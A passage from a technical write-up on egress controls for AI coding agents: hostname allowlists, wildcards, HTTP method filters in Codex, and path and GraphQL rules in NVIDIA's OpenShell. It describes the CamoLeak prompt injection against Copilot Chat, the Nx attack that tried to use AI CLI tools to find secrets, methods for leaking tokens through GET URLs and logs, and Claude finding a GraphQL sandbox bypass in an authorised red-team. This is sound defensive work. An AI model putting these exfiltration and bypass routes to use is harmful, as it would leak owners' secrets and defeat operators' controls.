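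A container registry can also serve images and refuse all uploads while complying with the standard that Docker Hub follows. That standard, Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec*, requires a registry to support pulls but only recommends that it support pushes. Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec Conformance Redesign* (2026) explains that the original conformance test suite also treated pulls and pushes as separate groups.

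Git's protocol also allows a host to serve only fetches. An administrator can disable either service, and the server must then answer requests for it with an error. GitHub could in principle offer a second hostname with git-receive-pack disabled, and agents could fetch from there.

A git host would gain less than crates.io did from serving reads on a separate host. A published package is a fixed file, so a CDN can copy it once and serve it to everyone. Rust's infrastructure documentation describes this arrangement for static.crates.io, where the CDN fetches each package from a storage bucket and keeps it for later requests. The Rust Blog's *crates.io development update* (2026) describes a newer feature, a source-code viewer, that also loads its files from the CDN and adds almost no work for the API servers. A smart git fetch is harder to move because the server prepares each reply according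 to the commits the client already has, and the protocol forbids caching that reply. This may help to explain why package registries adopted separate hosts first.

The announced reasons for crates.io rearranging its hosts were speed and reliability, and the benefit to allowlists was a side effect. Operators have no guarantee that this benefit will last, because a platform can rearrange its hosts again for equally unrelated reasons. They need to review a list that separates installing from publishing whenever the registry changes its addresses.

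A separate upload host helps only when the agent doesn't need to upload anything. An agent that releases its owner's Python package on PyPI must reach upload.pypi.org, which accepts packages from every PyPI account, including an attacker's.

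## Why trusted and hostile accounts share a hostname

A hostname rule can distinguish the owner's account from an attacker's only if the platform puts the tenant's name in the hostname, and many platforms put it elsewhere. Azure Blob Storage gives each storage account its own hostname, so an operator can list one account and omit the rest, but every PyPI account uploads to the same host.

### Where platforms put the tenant's name

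GitHub alone can identify the account in three places. A repository's address has the owner's name in the path, while a GraphQL query has it in the request body. A request to create a gist doesn't name an account, so GitHub uses the one that the credential belongs to.

An Amazon S3 address can put the bucket's name either at the start of the path, after a regional host such as s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com (path-style), or at the start of the hostname (virtual-hosted). AWS's *Virtual hosting of buckets* says both forms work in every region. Amazon intends to discontinue path-style addresses, but in September 2020 it postponed the change to give customers more time. As long as path-style addresses work, an allowlist entry for the regional host admits every bucket in that region.

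Google Cloud Storage offers a similar choice, but not in all of its tools. Google Cloud's *Request endpoints* describes an XML API that accepts the bucket's name in either the hostname or the path, and a JSON API that puts it in the path on storage.googleapis.com for both uploads and downloads. Google's command-line tool, gcloud, uses the JSON API, so it can't reach the bucket if an operator lists only the bucket's own hostname. Listing storage.googleapis.com instead lets the agent reach everyone's buckets.

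Azure's standard addresses begin with the name of the storage account, as in ACCOUNT.blob.core.windows.net, and the path identifies the container and file. According to Microsoft's *Storage account overview*, no two accounts in Azure can have the same name.

Customers of an AI API usually share one hostname, and the API key determines the account. All of Anthropic's API customers use api.anthropic.com, so the upload to an attacker's Anthropic account could pass an allowlist. PromptArmor extends the warning to any service that accepts authenticated writes, because an attacker may be able to supply the credential through injected text. The allowlist that Davidovich and colleagues used also includes hosts where the monitoring services Datadog and Honeycomb collect data from their customers' software, and these services also identify the customer by a key.

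Some addresses contain an identifier that doesn't reveal the tenant. GitHub redirects release file downloads to release-assets.githubusercontent.com, where the address has a number in place of the owner's and repository's names. Docker Hub identifies an image layer by a digest computed from its contents, so identical layers have the same digest whoever uploaded them. When someone signs in to download a Google Cloud Storage file in a browser, Google redirects the browser to a host under googleusercontent.com that begins with an arbitrary string of letters and digits. The path still names the bucket, but an operator can't list the host in advance without a wildcard.

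| Service | Where the tenant appears | Form of the address | Does an exact hostname identify one tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories | path | github.com/OWNER/REPOSITORY | no |
| GitHub's GraphQL API | body | api.github.com/graphql | no |
| GitHub with data residency | subdomain | ENTERPRISE.ghe.com | yes |
| S3, path-style | path | s3.REGION.amazonaws.com/BUCKET | no |
| S3, virtual-hosted | subdomain | BUCKET.s3.REGION.amazonaws.com | yes |
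| Google Cloud Storage, JSON API | path | storage.googleapis.com/storage/v1/b/BUCKET | no |
| Google Cloud Storage, XML API | path or subdomain | BUCKET.storage.googleapis.com for the subdomain form | only in the subdomain form |
| Azure Blob Storage | subdomain | ACCOUNT.blob.core.windows.net | yes |
| Anthropic's API | credential | api.anthropic.com | no |
| GitHub release files | opaque identifier | release-assets.githubusercontent.com | no |
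| Docker Hub layers | opaque identifier | production.cloudflare.docker.com | no |

### When an exact hostname is enough

The third row of the table refers to GitHub with data residency, a version for companies that need to keep their data in a particular region. Each company's services are on its own subdomain of ghe.com. According to GitHub, the company has its own container registry at containers.SUBDOMAIN.ghe.com instead of using ghcr.io, which all customers on the ordinary platform share. API requests also go to the company's own address.

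For such a company, a hostname rule can separate some of the four requests. The agent fetches from and pushes to its owner's repository on the company's subdomain, while the stranger's and the attacker's repositories are on github.com. If the agent never needs the stranger's code, the operator can leave github.com off the list, and the rule will handle all four requests correctly. If the agent does need that code, the operator has to allow github.com, which also allows the push to the attacker's repository.

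Allowlisting a bucket's exact hostname doesn't rule out domain fronting between two customers of the same service. S3 identifies the bucket from the request's Host header, so unless the service rejects a mismatched header, a client could open a tunnel to the permitted bucket's hostname and request a different bucket through it.

An exact entry can also fail if its hostname passes to another tenant. A company can create a DNS record that makes a name under its own domain an alias for an S3 bucket. AWS warns that if the company deletes the bucket but keeps the record, any AWS user can create a bucket with the same name and publish content under the alias. The unchanged allowlist entry would then permit traffic to a stranger's bucket. Whoever deletes the bucket should also remove the DNS record and the allowlist entry.

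### Wildcards admit the neighbours

If a platform gives each customer a subdomain of one parent domain, a wildcard for that parent allows traffic to every current and future customer. If *.amazonaws.com is allowed, an attacker can receive data just by creating a bucket. The wildcard also covers customers' virtual machines and load balancers, where an attacker can run any server software. Azure has the same problem. PromptArmor points out that a customer can register a virtual machine under cloudapp.azure.com with a name of their choice, and *.azure.com would match it.

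Fifteen of the 205 entries in Davidovich and colleagues' list are wildcards. Some, such as *.nixos.org, cover the hosts of a single project, but *.amazonaws.com and *.googleapis.com cover services that many customers share.

Operators may also create a wildcard without typing an asterisk, because products interpret the same entry differently.

| System | An entry for example.com matches | An entry for *.example.com matches |
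|---|---|---|
| Custom allowlist of Copilot's firewall | example.com and all its subdomains | not described |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | example.com and all its subdomains | example.com and all its subdomains |
| Davidovich and colleagues' proxy | example.com only | subdomains only |

GitHub documents the first row with an example entry, packages.contoso.corp, that also allows prod.packages.contoso.corp. The second row comes from GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, which covers a separate product for running agents in automated workflows. Davidovich and colleagues' list has a plain entry for azure.com, which admits one Microsoft website in their proxy. In Copilot's custom allowlist, the same entry would also admit customers' virtual machines under cloudapp.azure.com.

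Copilot's recommended allowlist includes crates.io, the host where Cargo publishes Rust packages. It also includes pypi.org, which allows access to PyPI's upload subdomain if recommended entries match subdomains as custom entries do.

GitHub is more careful with its own storage. Its *Copilot 허용 목록 참조*, the Korean edition of its list of hosts for Copilot, names 20 Azure storage accounts that hold results from GitHub's build service. It also lists one S3 bucket by its exact hostname and allows only the paths of particular buckets on storage.googleapis.com, such as the one for Dart packages. But it also includes shared hosts such as ghcr.io.

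Another part of the page, meant for company firewalls, includes usagereports*.blob.core.windows.net, an address for downloading Copilot usage reports. The fixed prefix makes this entry narrower than a wildcard for all of Azure Blob Storage, but it doesn't restrict the entry to GitHub. Microsoft's published naming rules require an account name to have 3 to 24 lowercase letters and digits and not already be in use, so another customer could choose a name with the same prefix.

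Operators can't always avoid wildcards, because the platform may require them. A company with data residency has its own GitHub subdomain, but GitHub's *Network details for GHE.com* also requires the company's clients to reach `*.githubusercontent.com` and `*.blob.core.windows.net`. The second entry allows traffic to every standard Azure Blob account to reach a few that belong to GitHub.

GitHub's *GHE.com 的网络详细信息*, a newer Chinese edition of the page, gives a partial remedy for companies that run GitHub's build machines inside their own Azure network. They can replace the wildcard with ten named accounts in the European Union, or with five in Australia or Japan. But they must still allow `*.web.core.windows.net`, the suffix for static websites that Azure customers host. Operators also have to add any new account that GitHub starts using.

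### How browsers tell subdomains apart

Browser developers had to decide long ago which subdomains belong to different owners. A website can set a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back, and can share it with other hosts under the same domain. Browsers once refused only cookies meant for a whole top-level domain such as .com, so a site could set a cookie that the browser would send to every website under .co.uk.

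Each registry sets its own policy, so no algorithm can work out from a hostname where one owner's part begins. Volunteers therefore maintain the Public Suffix List, a catalogue of the endings under which different parties can register names. A browser finds the listed suffix in a hostname, adds the label before it, and treats the result as one site. The list has a private section for companies that give subdomains to "mutually-untrusting parties".

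An older copy of the Public Suffix List has many Amazon entries, including s3.amazonaws.com, many regional S3 hosts, and the parent domains of customers' virtual machines and load balancers. If two customers have buckets at alpha.s3.amazonaws.com and beta.s3.amazonaws.com, the browser treats them as separate sites, and neither can set cookies for the other. An egress rule for *.amazonaws.com permits traffic to both without distinguishing between them.

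Some network firewalls already use the list to check wildcards. According to the list's website, they reject *.github.io, where GitHub's users publish websites, but allow *.github.com. A simple check that rejects a wildcard only if its parent is a listed suffix would miss *.amazonaws.com, because the older copy lists domains below amazonaws.com but not amazonaws.com itself. A better check also rejects a wildcard if any listed suffix lies beneath its parent. This may reject some entries that an operator considers safe, but the operator can then list the exact hosts.

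Even the better check detects only tenants with separate subdomains. Strangers can store data through GitHub's API and gist service, both of which are covered by *.github.com. The website still calls that wildcard safe, which is true in the sense that GitHub controls every host it covers. Browsers also can't distinguish tenants that share a hostname, and AWS advises against path-style addresses for websites on S3 because they can interfere with the browser's separation of sites.

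The list is also incomplete and can go out of date. Companies choose whether to submit their private domains, so an unlisted domain may still have many tenants. *Present and Future of the Public Suffix List* (2023), from the anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG, found that one or two volunteers maintained the list on a best-efforts basis. Firewalls must update their copy regularly and use the list's private section, which some software ignores. Chrome, for example, ignores it when deciding whether text in the address bar is a search or a domain name, according to Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses*.

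### When the account is trusted but its contents are public

Data could still leak past a control that identified the tenant perfectly and allowed writes only to the owner's account, as an attack in August 2025 showed. On 26 August, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool, on the npm registry. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. It then used the victim's GitHub credentials to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. *CVE-2025-10894*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the compromise 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

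The attackers needed no GitHub account of their own to collect the data, because anyone could read the repositories. The upload went to api.github.com, according to *s1ngularity* (2025), an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz. Any allowlist that included that host would have let the upload through.

GitHub disabled the repositories at 09:00 UTC on 27 August, after about eight hours of exposure. Wiz considers that long enough for the attackers and others to have downloaded them. More repositories appeared later that day as developers continued to install the malicious versions. GitGuardian, which monitors public GitHub activity for leaked secrets, reported 1,346 repositories in *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025). Of these, 1,079 contained at least one secret, for a total of 2,349 distinct secrets. About half the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them, since deleting a repository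 doesn't revoke the credentials in it. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* similarly reports over 2,000 unique secrets.

The script also tried to use AI command-line tools, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, to search for sensitive files. GitGuardian found that the tools had written the requested inventory on 95 of the 366 systems where the script tried this. Many of the tools appear to have refused, but that didn't prevent the upload because the script itself sent the data to GitHub.

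In a second phase, on 28 and 29 August, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 5,500 such repositories, belonging to more than 400 users and organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767, and found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them. By either count, the second phase exposed far more repositories than the first.

In September 2025, a self-spreading worm called Shai-Hulud infected other npm packages and also published stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories, often under the victims' own accounts.

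Neither attack depended on prompt injection, and most Nx victims appear to have been developers working on their own machines. The same danger exists when an agent installs a malicious package in a sandbox that contains a GitHub token and allows access to GitHub's API.

A safe write therefore requires more than a trusted owner. Writing data to a destination keeps it confidential only if everyone who can read the destination is authorised to read the data. A push to the owner's private repository usually meets this condition. A push of the same data to the owner's public repository fails it, because anyone on the internet can read that repository. The same applies to storage, since Google Cloud lets a bucket's owner make objects readable by anyone without signing in.

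A push to a repository looks the same whether the repository is private or public, because visibility is a setting on the platform. Even a proxy that reads the host, method, path, credential and body cannot determine from them who will be able to read the result. It would have to query the platform, or the operator would have to restrict the agent to a destination whose visibility is already known.

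Allowing writes only to private repositories doesn't suit open-source projects, where the agent's job is to publish code. A request that pushes a harmless commit can have the same host, method, path and credential as one that pushes a stolen secret, and differ only in the body. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping private data out of the agent's sandbox.

The second phase of the Nx attack also shows that a destination can be private when data is written to it and become public later. The attackers exposed thousands of repositories by changing a setting, without sending the files anywhere, so a filter that searched uploads for secrets would have found nothing. GitHub publishes an event whenever a repository becomes public, and an organisation can watch for it, but by then anyone can read the files.

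## Filtering by HTTP method

In the Nx attack, the malicious script stole data by creating a repository through GitHub's API, which requires a POST request. A proxy that refused every POST would have stopped the upload, even though it went to a commonly allowed host and to the victim's own account. OpenAI offers this kind of filter for Codex. Beyond the hostname, the filter needs only the request's method, which is a single word.

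### The setting in Codex

In Codex cloud, a user who turns on internet access for the agent can limit its requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. GET retrieves a resource, HEAD retrieves only its headers, and OPTIONS lists what the server supports. The limit blocks all other methods, including POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. The documentation describes one limit for the whole environment, so a user whose agent needs POST for one host would have to lift it for every host.

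On a developer's own machine, a local proxy does the filtering. The README for OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* describes a "limited" mode, intended for read-only access, that allows the same three methods. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists this mode and a "full" mode, and *Permissions* gives full network behaviour as the default.

The local proxy can apply the limit to HTTPS only if it terminates TLS, because a plain tunnel hides the method. In the first version of OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, dated 23 January 2026, limited mode applied the limit to unencrypted HTTP but let HTTPS tunnels through unchecked. Almost every host a developer needs uses HTTPS, so the mode restricted very little. Four days later, OpenAI changed it to block HTTPS tunnels altogether. On 24 February, OpenAI added TLS termination, which lets the proxy read the method and allow HTTPS reads.

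TLS termination is off by default, and without it limited mode blocks all HTTPS. The mode also blocks SOCKS5, a proxy protocol that can carry almost any kind of connection, including SSH, which git can use for pushes.

To get a read-only mode, a user has to change four defaults: turn on network access for commands, turn on the proxy, select limited mode and turn on TLS termination. Forgetting TLS termination breaks the agent's work but leaks nothing. It is worse to forget the proxy, because OpenAI then gives commands unrestricted direct access to the internet. Even with all four settings, the filter covers only sandboxed commands. MCP servers and app connectors have their own controls, so an agent with a GitHub connector may be able to write to GitHub through it.

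### The four requests under a method filter

A git fetch and a git push both begin with a GET and continue with a POST, so the method filter treats them alike.

| Request to github.com | What the owner wants | GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | POST allowed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch from the owner's repository | allow | refused (error) | allowed |
| Push to the owner's repository | allow | refused (error) | allowed |
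| Fetch from a stranger's repository | allow | refused (error) | allowed |
| Push to an attacker's repository | refuse | refused | allowed (error) |

The results are the same as for a domain rule that either omits or includes github.com. No rule based on host and method can get all four right, because the needed fetches and the forbidden push all include a POST to github.com.

With current versions of git, a blocked clone fails before the client receives the branch names. Git's "dumb" protocol would pass the filter, but github.com doesn't use it. An agent can still use GET requests to download single files or a snapshot of a repository as an archive. A snapshot lacks the project's history, and build tools that call git themselves won't use one without changes.

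The filter is more practical in Codex cloud, where setup scripts can clone repositories and install dependencies before the agent starts. The agent may then only need to read documentation or download a few files.

### Where the filter works

Outside git, many services follow HTTP's conventions closely enough that the method distinguishes reads from writes. Filtering by method is most useful for registries such as npm, RubyGems and Docker Hub, where users install and publish packages through the same host.

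| Service | Reads that still work | Reads that fail | Writes the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git on github.com | none | clone, fetch | push |
| GitHub's REST API | look up releases, files and issues | none of these | write files, open issues, create gists |
| GitHub's GraphQL API | none | queries | mutations |
| npm | install a package | check for security advisories | publish or stage a package |
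| PyPI | install a package | none | upload a package |
| Docker Hub | pull an image | none | push an image |
| Object storage | download an object | none | upload an object |

The GraphQL API has the same problem as git, so an operator who allows POST so that an agent can look up issues also lets it create them. Calls to a language model are usually POST requests too, so an agent that calls its model from inside the sandbox needs an exception for that API, which also lets it upload data to an attacker's account there.

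The filter stops the leak in OpenAI's example of a fake bug report, because the script sends its data in a POST request. But an attacker who knew about the filter could rewrite the script to put the data in the URL of a GET request.

### What HTTP means by a safe method

The filter relies on the HTTP standard's distinction between "safe" methods (GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and the diagnostic method TRACE) and all others. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. This lets search engines follow links and browsers preload pages without accidentally deleting or buying anything.

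The HTTP standard defines a safe method by what the client requests. The definition doesn't limit what data the request can carry, and a GET request can carry any text in its path or query string. The server may also do more than the client requested. For example, most servers log each request they receive, and the request still counts as safe under the standard because the client didn't request the log entry. An attacker who can read the log can recover any data the client put in the path or query string.

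Servers can also violate the standard. For example, a developer can build a link that deletes a page when someone follows it, and a proxy that checks only the method can't detect this.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a safe method that has a body, as POST does. If GitHub adopted it for GraphQL queries and git fetches, a proxy could allow those and still refuse mutations and pushes. But the body of a QUERY request could hold far more data than a URL, so allowing the method would make method filtering less useful for preventing leaks. Codex's list of three allowed methods omits QUERY, but a rule allowing all safe methods would let those bodies through once servers supported it.

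### Reads that an attacker can see

A read leaks data to an attacker only if the attacker can find out what the agent requested. On a shared platform, this depends on what the platform shows its tenants.

PromptArmor gives Google Forms as an example. A form's author can create links with some answers already filled in, and the URL contains those answers. According to PromptArmor, an attacker can use such a link to take data out with a GET request to docs.google.com. Organisations often allow that host so that agents can read the organisation's documents. Codex cloud's preset list includes google.com, which also covers docs.google.com if the list's entries match subdomains.

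Object storage offers a more general route. The owner of an Amazon S3 bucket can turn on access logs, which record details of requests, including the requested address. If an agent requests an object whose name contains a secret from an attacker's bucket, the log can reveal the secret to the attacker, even if the object doesn't exist and the service returns an error. Amazon doesn't guarantee that every request will appear in the log, and records may take hours to arrive, but the delay matters little if the secret is an access token that stays valid for months.

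GitHub shows the owner of a repository how many people visited or cloned it and which pages were popular, but provides no log of individual requests. Reading a stranger's repository on github.com is therefore a much worse way to send data out than reading from a stranger's bucket, although both use GET.

PromptArmor advises operators to ask whether a service issues "user-specific URLs that can be monitored". A customer's virtual machine under a cloud provider's domain is the clearest case, since the customer runs the server and sees everything in the request. An operator with a method filter still needs to ask this question about every host on the allowlist.

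### CamoLeak

In October 2025, the security company Legit Security described a leak that used only read requests through GitHub's own infrastructure. One of its researchers had found the flaw that June in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub's website. An attacker could use it to take secrets and source code from private repositories without the victim noticing. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

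The attacker hid instructions in a comment on a pull request, and Copilot followed them while it had access to the victim's private code. Its answer included images, which the victim's browser loaded automatically. GitHub's Content Security Policy restricted which hosts the page could load images from, but it allowed Camo, GitHub's own image proxy. Camo fetches images from outside servers so that readers' browsers don't contact those servers directly. According to Nudge Security's *CamoLeak* (2025), the attacker used image addresses that complied with the policy, and the requests for them carried encoded data out of the browser.

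In 2024, GitHub had fixed a similar flaw in Copilot Chat for the code editor VS Code. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks such flaws, had recorded earlier ones in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products. GitHub's fix was in effect a domain allowlist for images. It stopped the assistant from displaying images from untrusted domains, so that an attacker couldn't put private data in the address of an image on an outside server. CamoLeak got past the same kind of restriction on GitHub's website by sending its requests through a host that GitHub trusted.

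This time GitHub completely disabled images in Copilot Chat. It confirmed the fix as of 14 August 2025, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site.

The requests came from the victim's browser, so a proxy around an agent's sandbox would not have handled them. Even a method filter in the browser's path would have allowed them all, because browsers load images with GET requests. GitHub could remove the images because a chat assistant works well enough without them, but a coding agent that couldn't download anything would lose much more.

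### How much a URL can carry

Data in a URL can only use characters that URLs permit. The usual encoding, base64url, uses 64 characters (letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore), so each character represents 6 bits. If an attacker can use L characters of the URL, one request carries 6L bits, or 3L/4 bytes, and sending S bytes takes 4S/(3L) requests, rounded up.

If the attacker uses 1,500 characters, which most servers accept, one request carries 1,125 bytes. A 40-byte access token needs 54 characters, so it fits in one request, and a 1 MB file (a million bytes) takes 889 requests. The HTTP standard recommends that software support URLs of at least 8,000 bytes, so the last column of the table shows the result for 8,000 characters, ignoring the few that the hostname uses.

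| Data | Size | Requests with 1,500 characters | Requests with 8,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 40 bytes | 1 | 1 |
| Private key | 3,200 bytes | 3 | 1 |
| Long source file | 100 kB | 89 | 17 |
| Small archive | 1 MB | 889 | 167 |
| Large repository | 100 MB | 88,889 | 16,667 |

Without the filter, a single POST or PUT could carry the 1 MB archive. The filter turns that one upload into hundreds of requests, which are easier to notice and to stop with a request limit. But it doesn't make the transfer slow. At ten requests a second with 1,500-character URLs, the archive takes about a minute and a half and the large repository about two and a half hours. Compressing the data first would shorten both.

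These figures also cover only data sent in the URL. Headers can carry more, and a GET request can have a body, although the HTTP standard gives it no general meaning. A storage service would probably ignore the body, but an attacker's server behind a permitted wildcard could read it. WebSocket connections, which let both sides send data freely, also usually begin with a GET request. A proxy meant to limit volume should therefore refuse GET requests with bodies and block WebSocket connections that the task doesn't need.

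An operator can't protect the token by limiting the length of URLs. Docker Hub's layer addresses contain random-looking digests that are usually 64 characters long, so a limit that allows ordinary image downloads would also leave room for the 54 characters the token needs. An attacker could also split the token across several shorter requests.

Even an allowlist of exact URLs can let data leak if the attacker can see which ones the agent requests. Choosing one of n URLs conveys up to log₂ n bits. With 256 URLs, each request can convey 8 bits, so the agent can leak the 40-byte token in 40 requests, none of which contains any part of it.

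Logs help only partly with detection. The local Codex proxy can record the host, the method and its decision for each request, so an investigator could notice 889 requests to one bucket. It deliberately leaves out full URLs, paths and query strings, which avoids copying secrets into the log but makes the single request carrying a token look like any other download from that host.

A method filter is worth using for agents that only need to read, because it blocks simple uploads and makes bulk copying easier to notice. It doesn't protect short secrets such as tokens. Operators should assume an attacker can obtain any token the agent can read if even one allowlisted host lets tenants see the requests sent to them.

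## Filtering by path and by operation

A filter that checks only the HTTP method can't distinguish git fetches from pushes. A proxy that also reads the path can tell them apart, and on github.com it can restrict the agent to particular repositories.

### URL rules in GitHub's firewalls

The custom allowlist for Copilot's firewall accepts URLs as well as domains. A URL entry allows access only to the specified scheme and host, and only to the specified path and anything below it. In GitHub's example, an entry for project-1 on a company's package host also allows project-1/tags/latest, but not project-2 on the same host. Copilot's recommended allowlist has a URL entry for uploads.github.com that allows only paths under copilot/chat/attachments/.

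In principle, two such entries could handle the running example, one for the owner's repository and one for the stranger's. The firewall would then allow the three requests the owner wants and refuse the push to the attacker's repository. This would fail if the attacker maintained the library the agent needs, because an entry that allows fetches from a repository also allows pushes to it. GitHub describes no way to restrict a URL entry to certain methods.

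URL entries only add to what other entries allow. The firewall combines the organisation's list with the repository's, so a domain entry on either list makes a narrower URL entry for the same host redundant. The firewall also always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub, so URL entries are probably most useful for other services, such as a private package host.

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a similar setting, which works only if the operator turns on TLS termination. GitHub's *Network Permissions* gives two sample patterns. The first, `https://github.com/githubnext/*`, covers one organisation's repositories. The second, `https://api.github.com/repos/*/issues`, has an asterisk in place of the owner and repository names, so it covers the issues of every repository on GitHub. Unless something else restricts the HTTP method, an agent with a GitHub token could then open an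 issue in a stranger's public repository.

### NVIDIA's policy for one repository

NVIDIA's OpenShell can combine the path with the method and the program that makes the request. Its tutorial on GitHub access begins with a refused push and ends with a policy that opens a single repository. NVIDIA's rules for git and the REST API are as follows:

| Programs | Host | Method | Path | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
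| git | github.com | GET | OWNER/REPO.git/info/refs | start a fetch or a push |
| git | github.com | POST | OWNER/REPO.git/git-upload-pack | fetch |
| git | github.com | POST | OWNER/REPO.git/git-receive-pack | push |
| Claude Code, OpenCode, gh, curl | api.github.com | any | anything below repos/OWNER/REPO/ | REST API |

An operator can make the repository read-only for git by deleting the rule for git-receive-pack.

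According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, OpenShell's default policy lets git fetch from any repository on github.com but push to none. The tutorial's policy replaces that rule, so the agent can push to its owner's repository but can no longer fetch the stranger's library. The operator can restore the fetch by adding two rules for that library's repository, one allowing GET to info/refs and the other POST to git-upload-pack.

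| Request made by git | What the owner wants | Default policy | Tutorial's policy | Tutorial's policy with read rules for the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch from the owner's repository | allow | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Push to the owner's repository | allow | refused (error) | allowed | allowed |
| Fetch from a stranger's repository | allow | allowed | refused (error) | allowed |
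| Push to an attacker's repository | refuse | refused | refused | refused |

The last column is correct for all four requests, and it stays correct even if the attacker runs the library's repository, because git can only fetch from there. Git could still request the branch list that starts a push to that repository, but the proxy would block the upload. An operator can block that push request too by adding a condition on the service name in the query string, an option NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documents.

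The REST rule is looser than the git rules because it allows every method on every path under the repository's address, including the one for inviting collaborators. With a token that has enough permissions, an agent could give an attacker's account access to a private repository without pushing anything. Matching the owner's name in the path doesn't make every operation safe, so the operator should allow only the operations the task needs or add rules that deny the dangerous ones.

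The restriction to named programs is also weaker than it looks. OpenShell identifies the program that opened each connection and records a hash of its file on first use to prevent a later swap. But NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell also accepts a program if an ancestor (the program that started it, or one further up the chain) is on the list. Claude Code is on the list for the REST API and starts the commands that the agent runs, so the list excludes almost none of them. The git block is tighter because it names only git.

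### Where the same policy leaves GitHub open

The tutorial's policy also has a block for installing Python packages. Besides PyPI's download hosts, it lists github.com and api.github.com without path rules. The Python tools need GitHub because they download builds of Python itself from a project's releases there.

In OpenShell, an entry has request rules only if it specifies a protocol, and these two entries don't. The proxy still checks the host, port and program and terminates TLS, but NVIDIA states that it allows any HTTP method and path. A Python program can therefore push to the attacker's repository, which the git rules don't allow. Coding agents routinely write and run Python. One of the block's program entries even covers every program in a directory the agent can write to.

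The current schema requires any entry that uses a credential managed by OpenShell to name an inspected protocol, unless the operator makes an explicit exception. This should rule out the two bare GitHub entries in a sandbox where OpenShell manages the owner's GitHub token. It doesn't help in a sandbox without such a token, where the agent could still use one supplied by an attacker. The operator can fix the block directly by limiting it to GET requests for that one project's releases.

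Other small omissions can leave a host open. By default, OpenShell's proxy runs in "audit" mode, which logs a forbidden request and forwards it anyway. The tutorial's rules for git and the REST API switch to blocking, but a sample policy in the schema reference, meant to give read-only access to the npm registry, omits that setting from its npm entry. If the default applies, the proxy would log a request to publish a package and still forward it to npm.

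In NVIDIA's rules, an asterisk in a program's path matches a single file or directory name, but an asterisk in a URL path can match several segments, including the slashes between them. An operator who expects an asterisk to stop at a slash in URLs too will write rules that match more URLs than intended.

Path rules also depend on the proxy and the server reading a path the same way. If one treats an encoded slash as a separator and the other treats it as part of a name, they may resolve the same request to different resources. OpenShell refuses encoded slashes unless the operator allows them for a particular host. npm users may need to allow them, because the npm client encodes the slash in package names such as @scope/name.

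### Rules for GraphQL operations

An earlier version of NVIDIA's tutorial allowed any POST request to GitHub's GraphQL API, which uses a single path. An agent could therefore send any query or mutation that its token permitted.

A rule that checks only methods and paths must either allow or block an entire GraphQL API. The *Policy Reference* for agentsh, another agent sandbox, acknowledges this and tells users to put GraphQL services on a host allowlist instead, which brings back the problem with domain rules.

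NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes how, in the current version of the policy, the proxy parses the request body to determine whether it contains a query, a mutation or a subscription (a request for continuing updates). The proxy then checks the root fields, which are the top-level items the client asks for. In a mutation, each root field is an action such as createIssue. An allow rule applies only if every root field in the operation is on its list, while a deny rule applies if any root field is. If the policy forbids any operation in a batch, the proxy refuses the whole batch.

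Some clients send only a hash that stands for a query already stored on the server. The proxy can't determine from the hash what the request does, so it blocks the request by default. An operator who needs these requests must give the proxy a trusted list of hashes and their operations.

The tutorial's policy allows all queries and three mutations, which create an issue, update an issue and add a comment. This blocks much that the earlier version let through. For example, the tutorial has the user create a personal access token, which can allow an agent to create a public repository and put data there. Creating a repository isn't one of the three mutations, so the proxy now blocks it.

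The policy also explicitly denies deleting a repository, deleting a branch or tag, and changing branch protection. These denials are meant to protect the owner's repository from damage, and would take effect only if someone later widened the list of allowed mutations. The three allowed mutations pose a greater exfiltration risk, because each can send text to a place where strangers may read it.

The proxy can't restrict where that text goes. In NVIDIA's schema, a GraphQL rule can set conditions on an operation's type, name and root fields, but not on its arguments, and the repository is an argument. The policy therefore lets the agent create an issue in any repository where GitHub accepts one from the agent's token. The claim in the tutorial's summary that the policy denies API access to unlisted repositories is wrong.

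Rules that match an operation's name provide little security, because in GraphQL the client chooses the name. One of NVIDIA's sample rules denies mutations whose names begin with "Admin", but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the mutation. The root fields are a better basis for a rule because they determine what the server does.

The same gap exists for MCP servers. OpenShell can allow or deny an MCP tool by name but can't yet check most of what the agent passes to the tool. So a rule that allows a tool called create_issue lets the agent create issues in any repository the tool can reach.

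### An issue in the wrong repository

Pyry Haulos found this kind of gap in his own system, Airut, which lets people give Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos describes Airut's defences. A proxy limited REST requests by path and method, replaced the real credentials with stand-ins inside the sandbox, and rejected credentials that didn't belong to the owner. Airut also had a sandbox for continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run when code changes.

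Haulos had set up Claude to attack the sandbox every night and report any weakness. After several rounds, Claude found one. The proxy limited REST requests to two repositories, airutorg/airut and airutorg/sandbox-action, but allowed every POST request to /graphql. Claude used a createIssue mutation to open an issue in a third repository, airutorg/website. The proxy would have refused the equivalent REST request because of its path.

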